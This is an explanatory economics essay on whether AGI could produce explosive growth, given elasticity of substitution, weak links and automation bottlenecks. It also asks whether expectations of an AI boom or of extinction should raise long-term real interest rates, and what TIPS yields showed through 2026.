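Equating one chip with one worker is a guess. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, roughly ten to a thousand times what an H100 does. If AI needed that much computing to replace a person, 100 million chips could do the work of only 100,000 to 10 million people. But at one doubling a year, AI would still match 100 million workers three to ten years later. The delay could be shorter, because AI does many tasks with far less computing than a brain uses.

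Slow adoption would not necessarily prevent the boom either. Cunningham supposes the economy closes 3.5% of the gap between actual and possible output each year, so that half of any fixed gap would remain after twenty years. If possible output doubles every year, actual output grows by about 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 56% in the fifth, because the gap keeps widening. This assumes that organisations change faster the further behind they fall. Pressure from new competitors will make some do so, but a hospital that is ten years out of date may not reorganise any faster than one that is two years out of date.

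The bigger difficulty is that Cunningham's AGI can do every task a person can, including physical tasks through robots. Machines could do most cognitive labour long before they could do every physical task, and until then people would still have to build houses and nurse the sick.

### When thinking is plentiful and hands are scarce

How much this holds back growth depends on how easily the economy can use cognitive work in place of physical work. A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs bricklayers, but a shop can replace much of its floor space and staff with a good website. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose cognitive work becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical work. If firms then use about 10% more of it relative to physical work, the elasticity is 1. If they use only about 5% more, the elasticity is 0.5,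 and cognitive work's share of total spending falls.

Suppose cognitive and physical work start with equal weight in an economy, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Output is then 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/P), where output, C (cognitive work) and P (physical work) are all measured as multiples of today's levels. If physical work stays fixed, the second term stays at 0.5, so output can never more than double, however much cognitive work grows.

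| Amount of cognitive work | Output at elasticity 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.19 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.19 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.19 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

A doubling of output over ten years is growth of about 7% a year, and more cognitive work adds nothing after that. At an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold rise in cognitive work over the same decade multiplies output by ten, which is growth of about 26% a year, and growth can continue afterwards.

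The elasticity also affects who gets paid. At 0.5, a hundredfold rise in cognitive work cuts its share of spending from 50% to 1%. Output nearly doubles, but spending on cognitive work falls to about a twenty-fifth of its previous level, and almost all the gains go to suppliers of physical work. At an elasticity of 1, the share stays at 50%, so sellers of cognitive work would collect ten times as much as before.

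Kording and Marinescu (2025) build a fuller version of this model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, wanted to turn the disagreement between their fields into one about measurable quantities. They divide the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers work people can do remotely. A school uses both, for example, because better teaching materials don't replace classrooms or somebody to manage the children. If the elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 0.6 and the physical sector is fixed, output levels off however fast AI grows. Output has no ceiling if the sectors are good substitutes. In their main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as workers who lose intelligence jobs crowd into physical ones.

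Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu take their figure of 0.6 from studies of how American manufacturers substitute capital for labour. The ceiling depends heavily on this choice. In the equal-weight example, it is 2 times today's output at 0.5, 2.8 times at 0.6, 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9, which is too high to matter to investors.

The evidence cited for diminishing returns to extra intelligence is mixed. One useful precedent is that computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point a year to growth at their peak. A Danish study found that chatbots saved their users about 3% of their time, but that was before companies had capable agents.

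The ceiling on output can also rise. If former office workers took physical jobs and, with enough tools, raised the amount of physical work by half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from twice today's output to three times. Robots could raise it much further, but they have improved slowly. By Kording and Marinescu's figures, the average price of an industrial robot fell about fivefold in thirty years, while the cost of a given AI task halves roughly every six months.

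### Weak links

Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. In an illustrative calculation by Jones, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), replacing all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19%. That matches an elasticity of 0.2 in the table, which assumes that weak links limit output severely.

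American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars, antibiotics and the internet. The country may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%, so the steady rate doesn't show that AI will leave growth unchanged. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. To measure which tasks firms automated each year, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they describe as heroic.

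In the model's projections, automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth still reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30%, compared with 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes the difference partly to earlier automation. Cunningham argues that an economy with bottlenecks that only people can clear does not yet have AGI. That is true by his definition, but it implies that automating most cognitive labour might not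 be enough to make growth much faster.

### When machines can do all the essential work

Restrepo models what happens after the last bottleneck is gone, dividing work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at its present level while everything else grows. Restrepo suggests that this includes hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics.

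As computing power grows, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, including physical work. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. Until then, extra computing power becomes less and less valuable unless people do more of the work that goes with it. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, a worker's labour is worth only as much as the computing power needed to replace it.

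Labour's share of income then shrinks even if nobody takes a pay cut. Suppose people's work is worth 100 units of computing and machines supply another 100, so each earns half the income. If computing doubles every year for ten years, machines supply 102,400 units and labour's share falls to about 0.1%, although people still earn 100 units. Supplementary work does not prevent this fall, because its pay cannot rise above the cost of automating it.

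Restrepo finds that workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AGI, because a group of them could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if they have to compete with data centres for land and electricity. Even if it holds, any particular worker could still earn less. Customers who insist on human teachers or therapists might preserve some jobs, but Cunningham thinks this would affect who earns the income more than how much the economy produces.

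In Restrepo's model, automating science makes growth faster still, but growth does not keep accelerating. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a 1% rise in research effort eventually improves technology by about 0.35%. With that figure, output in Restrepo's model would grow about 1.35 times as fast as computing power. Growth stays steady partly because Restrepo assumes that the growth of computing power does not depend on output. If a richer economy built chips faster, growth could keep accelerating.

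This result is about the long run, and Restrepo gives no dates. For someone pricing a 30-year bond, it matters whether the last bottleneck disappears in 2040 or 2140.

### Acemoglu's 0.7%

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on each. Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within ten years and that businesses would gain about 14% on those tasks (Fortune, *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains*, 2024). This gives about 0.7% more productivity after ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

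Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objected that Acemoglu had excluded gains from better science because they might take more than ten years. Large gains in years 10 to 15 would matter to anyone holding shares or long bonds. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure, according to Jones and Tonetti.

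Newer data also make Acemoglu's estimate look too low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that the tasks AI already affects account for 14% of American labour income. They assume that people use AI for a tenth of that work, and start with productivity gains of 35% to 57% where they use it. Since labour receives 60% of national income, Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 0.25% to 0.4% by the middle of 2026. That would be roughly half of Acemoglu's ten-year total, although the inputs are rough.

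Acemoglu's figure is a forecast of limited automation, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if machines did most cognitive labour.

### Half of cognitive work by 2030

The most extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues comes much closer to that case. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, robots make no special progress, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. American GDP ends up 32% higher than without AI, and growth over the final year reaches 15%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to this scenario, and in their modest scenario AI adds only 1.6% to GDP. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, published the paper.

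Productivity rises by 13%, which accounts for less than half of the 32% gain. Most of the rest comes from a capital stock 56% larger than it would have been, because machines need investment before they can do people's work. The 15% growth rate also depends on how suddenly the gain arrives. If the same 32% arrived evenly over ten years, it would add about 2.8 percentage points a year and bring growth to nearly 5%, the rate that Halperin thinks would be hard to detect from interest rates. A slower transition would give companies more time to invest, so the eventual gain might be larger.

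In this scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is almost unchanged, but cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been and other wages are 34% higher. Capital income rises by 81%, but much of the increase goes to pay for the new capital, so existing owners do not receive all of it. The income from each unit of capital rises by only about 16%, and the annual return after wear and tear rises from 6.5% to 8.3%.

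Korinek and colleagues estimate that faster research improves technology by just 0.6% by 2030, while Cunningham gets an enormous effect from the same kind of growth model. They differ because Cunningham counts AI researchers, whose number doubles every year, whereas Korinek and colleagues count research spending and assume that AI raises it only by the same percentage as it raises GDP. If a dollar buys far more research as AI gets cheaper, their method misses most of the gain, and they say their estimate is probably a lower bound. Physical experiments and regulatory approval would still limit the pace of innovation even with unlimited AI, according to work by the economist Ben Jones that Agrawal and colleagues describe.

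### What GDP leaves out

AI could improve people's lives faster than GDP grows. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses free digital services and many improvements in quality, as the economists Coyle and Poquiz argue in the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues. Suppose a family stops paying a tutor $50 a week and uses a free AI tutor that teaches just as well. The family now has $50 a week to spend on something else, but GDP no longer includes any tutoring for their child.

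Health could be a larger omission. If AI helped researchers find treatments for cancer and heart disease, people might gain many years of healthy life. Conversable Economist suggests those years could matter more to them than the extra economic output. GDP would include what patients paid for the treatments but not the value of the added years. Shareholders wouldn't capture that value either if competition made the treatments cheap.

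## Should expecting AGI raise long-term interest rates?

Faster future growth can affect bond prices today only if people who expect it act differently now. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that people would save less if they expected either a boom or extinction. Their argument starts from consumption smoothing, the idea that people prefer to spread their spending evenly over their lives.

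### From saving to interest rates

Suppose a woman spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $51,000 next year. She is slightly impatient and values next year's pleasures 1% less than this year's. An extra dollar also matters less to her the more she spends, and would be worth half as much if her spending doubled. She will lend a dollar for a year only if she gets about $1.03 back. Two of the three extra cents make up for the dollar mattering less when she is spending more next year, and the third makes up for the wait.

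If she expects to spend $65,000 next year, she will want about $1.31 back. If she expects to spend $51,000 but sees a 10% chance that everyone will die before she is repaid, she will want about $1.14, because the repayment would be useless to her if that happened.

If most people think this way, rather than just one person, more of them want to borrow and fewer want to lend. Every loan needs a lender, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that a smaller supply of savings raises the interest rate just as a smaller supply of apples raises the price of apples.

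Companies also push rates up when they borrow to build data centres. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thought such borrowing was probably already raising rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made both arguments in a speech in February 2026. He expected AI to increase investment and to make households save less because they expected higher wages.

Others at the Federal Reserve disagree with Barr (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026, _Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?_). Kevin Warsh, its chair, and Stephen Miran, who spoke as a governor in 2025, think AI will let the economy produce much more without causing inflation. The Federal Reserve could then keep real interest rates lower for some time. This is mostly an argument about short-term rates. Chow and colleagues point out that a central bank can move real rates for a while because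 wages and prices adjust slowly, but that over decades they do adjust, and expected growth matters more. The interest rate on a 30-year bond depends mainly on those later decades.

### The formula

Economists can write the woman's reasoning as a formula that also allows for uncertainty:

r = i + x + cg − c²v/2

Here r is the real interest rate, i is impatience, and x is the yearly risk of human extinction. g is expected growth in consumption per person, and v is the variance of that growth, which measures how far it might differ from what people expect.

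The coefficient c measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If c is 1, as in the woman's case, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. If c is 2, they value it a quarter as much. Economists usually put c somewhere between 0.5 and 5. With impatience of 1%, c = 1 and no uncertainty or extinction risk, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2% and growth of 30% gives 31%. Even at c = 0.5, growth of 30% would give an extraordinary rate of 16%.

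Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save partly as insurance. An extra dollar is most useful if things turn out badly, so bad outcomes weigh more in decisions to save than equally likely good ones. If growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the last term lowers the interest rate by 0.5 percentage points when c is 1 and by 4.5 points when c is 3. News that raises expected growth can therefore lower interest rates if it also makes growth much less certain.

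By the same logic, someone who fears that AI will kill everyone has a reason to sell bonds, because nobody would be left to enjoy their savings. If a catastrophe instead left most people alive but halved what they could consume, each dollar they had saved would be worth twice as much to them (at c = 1). Fear that AI will ruin the economy is therefore a reason to buy bonds.

### Do interest rates follow growth in practice?

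To test the formula, many earlier researchers estimated real interest rates by subtracting an inflation forecast, based on past inflation, from the interest rate on ordinary bonds. In September 2023, that forecast could have been 3.7%, the American inflation rate over the previous year, while professional forecasters expected only 2.7%.

In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. For a larger sample, they took the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation, which were available for 89 countries. They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default. They checked whether real rates rose when forecasters raised their forecasts of growth over the next ten years.

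Real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage points for each extra percentage point of expected growth, depending on the method, and by 0.53 on average. That average is about half of Halperin's rule of thumb, which is that real rates rise one point for each point of expected growth. Even so, at 0.53, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points.

That calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The main results exclude every case where forecasters changed their growth forecast by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although including those cases gave similar results. Nobody has observed what happens when expected growth rises by 28 points. Changes in growth forecasts also explained no more than a tenth of the variation in real rate changes. Chow and colleagues reply that a boom on the scale of transformative AI would outweigh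 the other influences, which is reasonable for growth of 30% but much less so for 5%.

Higher real rates also tended to precede faster actual growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. These data contain fewer independent cases than they seem to, because the periods overlap (the decades starting in 2005 and 2006 share nine years) and the four economies tend to grow together.

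None of these comparisons proves that growth expectations cause interest rates to rise. An investment boom, for instance, could raise both. Chow and colleagues planned to use patent announcements to isolate the effect of growth expectations, but they had not finished that test as of 2023. They repeated the causal claim in the abstract of a later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), but acknowledged that other recent research had found otherwise.

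The evidence on how fear of death affects saving and education comes mostly from individuals. After a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is much less evidence for whole countries. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where more of them feared nuclear war, but this is only a correlation.

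### What would a 30-year bond yield?

A bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years shows how the formula works. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what investors believe. Impatience is 1%, c is 1 and growth is 2%, so the bond yields 3%. Investors then learn that growth may jump to 30% a year from year ten.

| Chance of the jump | Price of the bond | Yield |
|---|---|---|
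| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.7% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% |
| 80% | $8.25 | 8.3% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

(All growth and interest compound continuously.)

If investors are certain of the boom, they will pay only 15 cents for the bond, because they will be so rich in 30 years that $100 will hardly matter to them. If they are certain there will be no boom, they will pay $40.66. At even odds they will pay the average of the two prices, $20.40, mainly as protection in case the boom never comes. That price gives a yield of 5.3%. Averaging the two yields instead would give 12.3%, which is far too high.

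A low yield is therefore much better evidence against investors being confident of explosive growth than against their seeing a modest chance of it. Nobody can observe impatience directly, and if it were 0.3% instead of 1%, a yield of 3% would fit a 20% chance of the boom. To fit an 80% chance, impatience would have to be about minus 4.3%, which is very hard to believe because it means people would much rather have things later than sooner.

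Expecting extinction has almost the same effect on yields as expecting a boom. If investors see a 20% chance that everyone will die before the bond pays out, and no chance of a boom, the yield is again 3.7%. At a 50% chance of extinction, it is again 5.3%. We therefore could not tell from bond yields alone whether investors expected AI to cause a boom or extinction.

It would also be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expect a small chance of an enormous boom or a good chance of a moderate one. A 50% chance of growth rising to 5% from year ten would give a yield of 3.9%, close to the 3.7% for a 20% chance of growth rising to 30%. Even certainty of 5% growth would give a yield of only 5.0%. This supports Halperin's claim that growth of 5% would be hard to infer from interest rates.

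The choice of c has little effect on the result. If c is 0.5 and impatience is 2%, the bond still yields 3% without a boom, and a 50% chance of a boom raises the yield to 5.1% instead of 5.3%. The difference is small because the bond is nearly worthless in a boom under either choice of c.

The effect depends heavily on when the bond matures. A ten-year bond would yield 3% in every row of the table, because it pays out just as the boom begins. Interviewer David Beckworth asked Halperin whether the eventual cold death of the universe should make interest rates high today. Halperin replied that it would, but only for bonds maturing that far ahead.

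### New goods and longer lives

All of this assumes that an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. The economics writer Nicholas Decker questions this assumption in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Growth gives people new and better things, such as television, as well as more of what they already have. If AI greatly improved what a dollar could buy, people might save more now to spend later, and interest rates could fall.

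Longer life might be the best example of how AGI could make future money more valuable. One commenter suggested this in *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, and another agreed that it might, depending on how much the extra years cost. A 40-year-old who expects a treatment in 2050 to add 30 healthy years has a strong reason to save if it will cost $500,000, but no need to save for it if it will cost $50.

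Chow and colleagues accept the point in principle, citing work by Phil Trammell which shows that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. In that case, the prospect of a boom would not raise interest rates. They also concede that if people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's, growth that made everyone richer together would give nobody a reason to save less. Neither exception applies to extinction, because savings have no value to people who do not survive to spend them.

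But the new goods would have to be enormously valuable to cancel the effect of 30% growth. In the bond example, the boom leaves people about 270 times richer after 30 years than they would otherwise have been. To keep the bond's price from falling, the new goods would have to make an extra dollar about 270 times more useful. If they made it only 20 times more useful, the yield would still rise to 11.7% if the boom were certain. If the boom had even odds, the yield would be 5.1%, hardly less than without the new goods. The objection is much stronger if growth is only 5%, because the boom would then leave people less than twice as rich as they would otherwise have been.

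### Saving to own the machines

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a different reason to save. In its model, machines take over all human labour on the day transformative AI arrives, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Wages then go to whoever controls the machines, and richer households control more of them. In the main version, a household 10% richer on that day gets 10% more of the machine labour.

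Households therefore compete to be rich when AGI arrives. The total supply of machine labour is fixed, so one household can get a larger share only if others get less. Because they all cut spending to get ahead, none of them gains on the others, and they all end up worse off than if they had agreed not to compete.

Despite all this saving, one-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. This happens because households get their share of machine labour by owning capital, such as buildings and equipment, not by lending money. If capital earns 2% a year in rent and the chance of getting more machine labour is worth another 10%, nobody will lend for less than about 12%. The rent falls as households accumulate more capital, so interest rates in this model can be high even when the returns from using the equipment are poor.

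The result depends on that distinction between owning and lending. If bonds also gave a household a share of the machine labour, they would be as attractive as capital, and the extra saving would probably push interest rates down. Maresca does not specify whether wealth would turn into control over AI through markets or through politics, so it is hard to know whether bondholders would get a share.

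The size of the effect also depends on who believes in AGI. Maresca assumes that every household shares the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra or of the website Metaculus, but acknowledges that most households probably expect life to go on much as before. If only a few people expected AGI, they would have to control a lot of money to move rates that far. Chow and colleagues note that professional investors' expectations can affect interest rates even if households never think about the future.

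### What if only some people get rich?

By 2026 Maresca had built a model, presented in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The simple formula, with impatience of 1% and c = 1, would give a rate of 12%. In the model, yields fall slightly on bonds of every length, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

The simple formula treats the economy as one average person, but households in Maresca's model differ from one another. To see how that could matter, suppose the woman who spends $50,000 this year now thinks there is a 95% chance that AI will raise her spending to $60,000 next year and a 5% chance that it will take her job and leave her with $12,500. On average, she expects to spend 15% more. If that increase were certain, she would want about 16% interest on a loan. But if she lost her job, an extra dollar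 would be worth four times as much to her as it is now, so she is willing to lend at less than 2%. If everyone faces the same odds, the economy can grow by 15% while almost everyone is eager to save.

Chow and colleagues had already considered this kind of personal risk. In one version, it lowers interest rates by a fixed amount, and faster growth still raises them by as much as before. Expectations of AGI can lower interest rates only if AGI itself makes people's own futures riskier. This seems quite plausible, since the machines that speed up growth could also take people's jobs.

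Interest rates would then depend heavily on what people expected governments to do. Halperin hopes that an economy growing this fast would produce enough for institutions to share some of the gains with everyone. If the woman trusted them to replace her lost income, she would have no reason to save for the bad case and would want 16% again. Low interest rates could therefore mean that investors do not expect AGI, or that they expect it but doubt that the gains will be shared.

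Interest rates could also fall if AI raises total saving. Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it, and that this lowers interest rates over time. If workers save 5% of their income and owners save 40%, a fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 45%, as in the most extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, would raise total saving from 19% of income to 24%. With more money available to lend, borrowers can pay lower interest rates.

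In Caballero's model, optimism about AI first raises interest rates, because companies want to invest and owners have to put off spending to fund the investment. Rates end up lower only after the economy has built up much more capital. A 30-year bond would cover both periods, so its yield could rise or fall depending on how long the buildup took.

The *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found a similar rise and fall in one of its scenarios. The natural rate of interest, meaning the real rate when the economy is in balance, goes up if AI gives productivity a limited boost or makes growth explode. In the scenario where the rate later falls, displaced workers can no longer afford what the machines produce, so companies see less reason to automate further, growth slows, and the natural rate drops below its level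 before AI.

Halperin objected to a looser version of this argument in the Citrini essay, saying that the income has to go somewhere and someone has to be spending what the economy produces. That is a good answer to the idea that spending would vanish, but it does not show that interest rates would stay high. If rich owners save most of their income, rates may have to fall a long way before anyone wants to borrow and spend those savings.

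Halperin's broader reply is that the growth rates under discussion are so high that the details hardly matter. He told the Mercatus Center that growth of 30%, or even a little over 10%, would certainly push up interest rates a lot. But Maresca's later model has growth of 11% and a safe rate near zero. The disagreement is about whether bond buyers expect to share in the boom or fear being left out of it. The cross-country evidence can't settle that, because it comes from periods when growth did not threaten to replace most workers.

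If Maresca is right, shares would react far more than bonds. In the 2026 model, the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. With the safe rate near zero, someone looking only at bond yields would see nothing unusual.

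## What have interest rates shown so far?

If bond buyers had begun to expect an AI boom or human extinction, long-term real interest rates should have risen. They have risen by more than three percentage points since 2021, but more than half of that increase came before most investors had thought much about AI. Yields have also tended to fall around releases of better AI models.

### From below zero to 3%

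The yield on 30-year TIPS is the simplest measure of the long-term real rate. In November 2021 it was negative, so buyers accepted a small annual loss after inflation for three decades.

| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | −0.44% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| August 2025 (auction) | 2.65% |
| February 27, 2026 | 2.43% |
| March 27, 2026 | 2.78% |
| June 11, 2026 | 2.72% |
| August 20, 2026 | 3.02% |
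| September 24, 2026 | about 2.95% |

The figures for 2021 and June 2026 come from *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026), a page of Treasury data, and those for February and March from *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). When Halperin quoted 2.75% on March 31, the rate was near its high for the year so far.

The 30-year real yield went higher in the summer. Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, reported that the yield at the Treasury's August 20 auction, 2.973%, was the highest at any 30-year TIPS auction since October 2001. A year earlier it had been 2.65%, according to Enna (2025), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.650%*. The record is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the Treasury issued no 30-year TIPS between late 2001 and February 2010. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, put the market yield slightly higher on the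 day of the auction, at 3.02%, and at about 2.95% five weeks later. The ten-year real yield was still high in December, at 2.91% on the 2nd, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, put it at 2.95% on the 6th.

The Treasury had first sold August's 30-year bond in February, at a real yield of 2.473%, and its price had since fallen by about a tenth.

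Nominal yields, which include compensation for inflation, followed a similar path. The nominal 30-year yield rose from 4.63% on February 27 to 5.66% on October 5, then fell to 5.30% by November 23, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). The gap between nominal and real 30-year yields, a rough measure of the inflation investors expect, had stayed mostly between 2.2% and 2.3% for two years, according to Enna. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) likewise found that real yields accounted for most of the rise in ten-year nominal yields since February. So investors were mainly demanding a higher return after inflation. If the gap was still 2.25% on October 5, the 30-year real yield was about 3.4%, well above its August high.

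A bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, costs about $62 at the 1.6% yield of late 2022 and about $42 at 2.95%, or roughly a third less. Such a bond would be almost worthless if AI caused growth to jump to 30% a year from year ten. If investors gave that boom no chance in 2022 and nothing else had changed since, the lower price would mean that they now give it a chance of about one in three, but a lot else has changed.

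### Growth, borrowing, deficits or the Federal Reserve

The timing of the rise suggests that AI did not cause all of it. The 30-year real yield had risen by 3.4 percentage points by September 2026, but two of those points came by the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve was raising short-term rates quickly that year to fight inflation, which is a much likelier cause of the early increase than expectations of AGI.

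War explains part of the rise in 2026. The yield hit its low for the year on February 27, the day before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and was 0.35 percentage points higher four weeks later. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows similar jumps in TIPS yields after the war began and after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs. Neither event made AGI more likely. Halperin's figure of 2.75% came from a month when real rates had just jumped for reasons that had little to do with growth.

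Christensen and Rudebusch tried to measure how much of the longer rise came from particular kinds of news. They used four estimates of the natural rate of interest, all based on TIPS prices and covering the short-term real rates that investors expect five to ten years ahead. All four exclude the extra return investors want for holding long bonds, and some also adjust for how easily investors can sell TIPS. From their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, the estimates rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points. Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in the three-day windows around each kind of news.

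| Days counted | Average change in the natural rate |
|---|---|
| All days | +116 basis points |
| Around 52 pieces of federal budget news | +23 |
| Around 26 AI release dates | −28 |
| Around Federal Reserve policy meetings | −23 |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and the other two kinds of news had the opposite effect. One point in the method's favour is that, before 2020, the windows around Federal Reserve meetings captured nearly all of the long decline in interest rates. But it misses anything investors learn gradually, such as when a fund manager comes to believe in AGI over six months of using a coding agent. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, since natural rates seem to have risen in many countries.

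Government deficits are the most popular explanation. Ma (2026) reported in April that the American government already owed $39 trillion and was borrowing $2 trillion more a year, and that the International Monetary Fund had warned that Treasury bonds were losing their advantage as a safe investment. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, also argues that the premium investors once paid for the bonds' safety has eroded. If so, part of the rise in TIPS yields is extra interest that investors demand for lending to the American government, and is weak evidence of how fast they expect the economy to grow.

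It is less clear whether deficits are large enough to explain the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 estimate that real long-term rates rise by about 25 basis points when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. Even at that rate, the deficit would have to grow by more than 5% of GDP to explain the rise in the 30-year yield since the end of 2022. Many later estimates are only 1 to 6 basis points. But those studies mostly use data from before 2010, when the debt was much smaller and investors may have worried less about each addition to it.

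AI companies are also borrowing heavily. Fund managers told Axios that these companies' bonds compete with long Treasury bonds for the same buyers and push up yields (*Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition*, 2026). An investor quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2026) put the companies' capital expenditure at $750 billion to $850 billion a year. They borrow only part of that, and even the full amount would be less than half of what the government borrows. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that many of these companies now pay noticeably more than the government to borrow. That makes their bonds less like Treasuries and less likely to compete with them.

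Borrowing by AI companies could help explain high rates, but it would be stronger evidence of what the companies expect than of what bond buyers expect. A pension fund can demand a higher yield because more bonds are for sale, without having any opinion about AGI.

The Federal Reserve can also move long-term yields, though not easily by the amounts in question. If it kept short-term real rates two percentage points higher for three years, the average over 30 years would rise by only 0.2 points. The Treasury has tried to push yields down. The day before the August auction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the department would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds. According to Enna, 30-year yields briefly fell by about nine basis points and then partly recovered.

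### A week when AI shares fell

AI shares fell in the week of the November 2026 midterm elections as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. Robin Brooks, an economist who blames deficits for high long-term yields, used the fall to test the AI explanation (Brooks, 2026, *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*). Brooks reasoned that if expectations about AI had been holding up long-term yields, the yields should have fallen too.

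Brooks looked only at nominal yields. The two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the "10y10y forward" rate did not. This is the rate investors can lock in today for a ten-year loan starting in ten years. If ten-year bonds yield 5% and twenty-year bonds 5.3%, the forward rate is about 5.6%, because the rates for the two decades have to average 5.3%. Brooks concluded that investors were demanding higher long-term yields because of deficits.

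Brooks also looked at that Friday's jobs report, which showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs, against a forecast of 70,000. The two-year yield rose by five basis points. He argued that if American growth depended heavily on AI, the bad week for AI shares should have made the yield rise by less than it usually does after a surprise of that size.

The forward rate is the more useful of the two pieces of evidence because it covers roughly 2036 to 2046, when someone who expects AGI within ten years should expect growth to be fastest. If investors had priced in that growth, new rules that seriously delayed AI should have lowered the rate. It barely moved, so expectations of a boom after 2036 were probably not adding much to long-term yields. The test is less informative about the coming decade, because the ten-year yield did fall, as it might if investors expected AI companies to borrow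 less.

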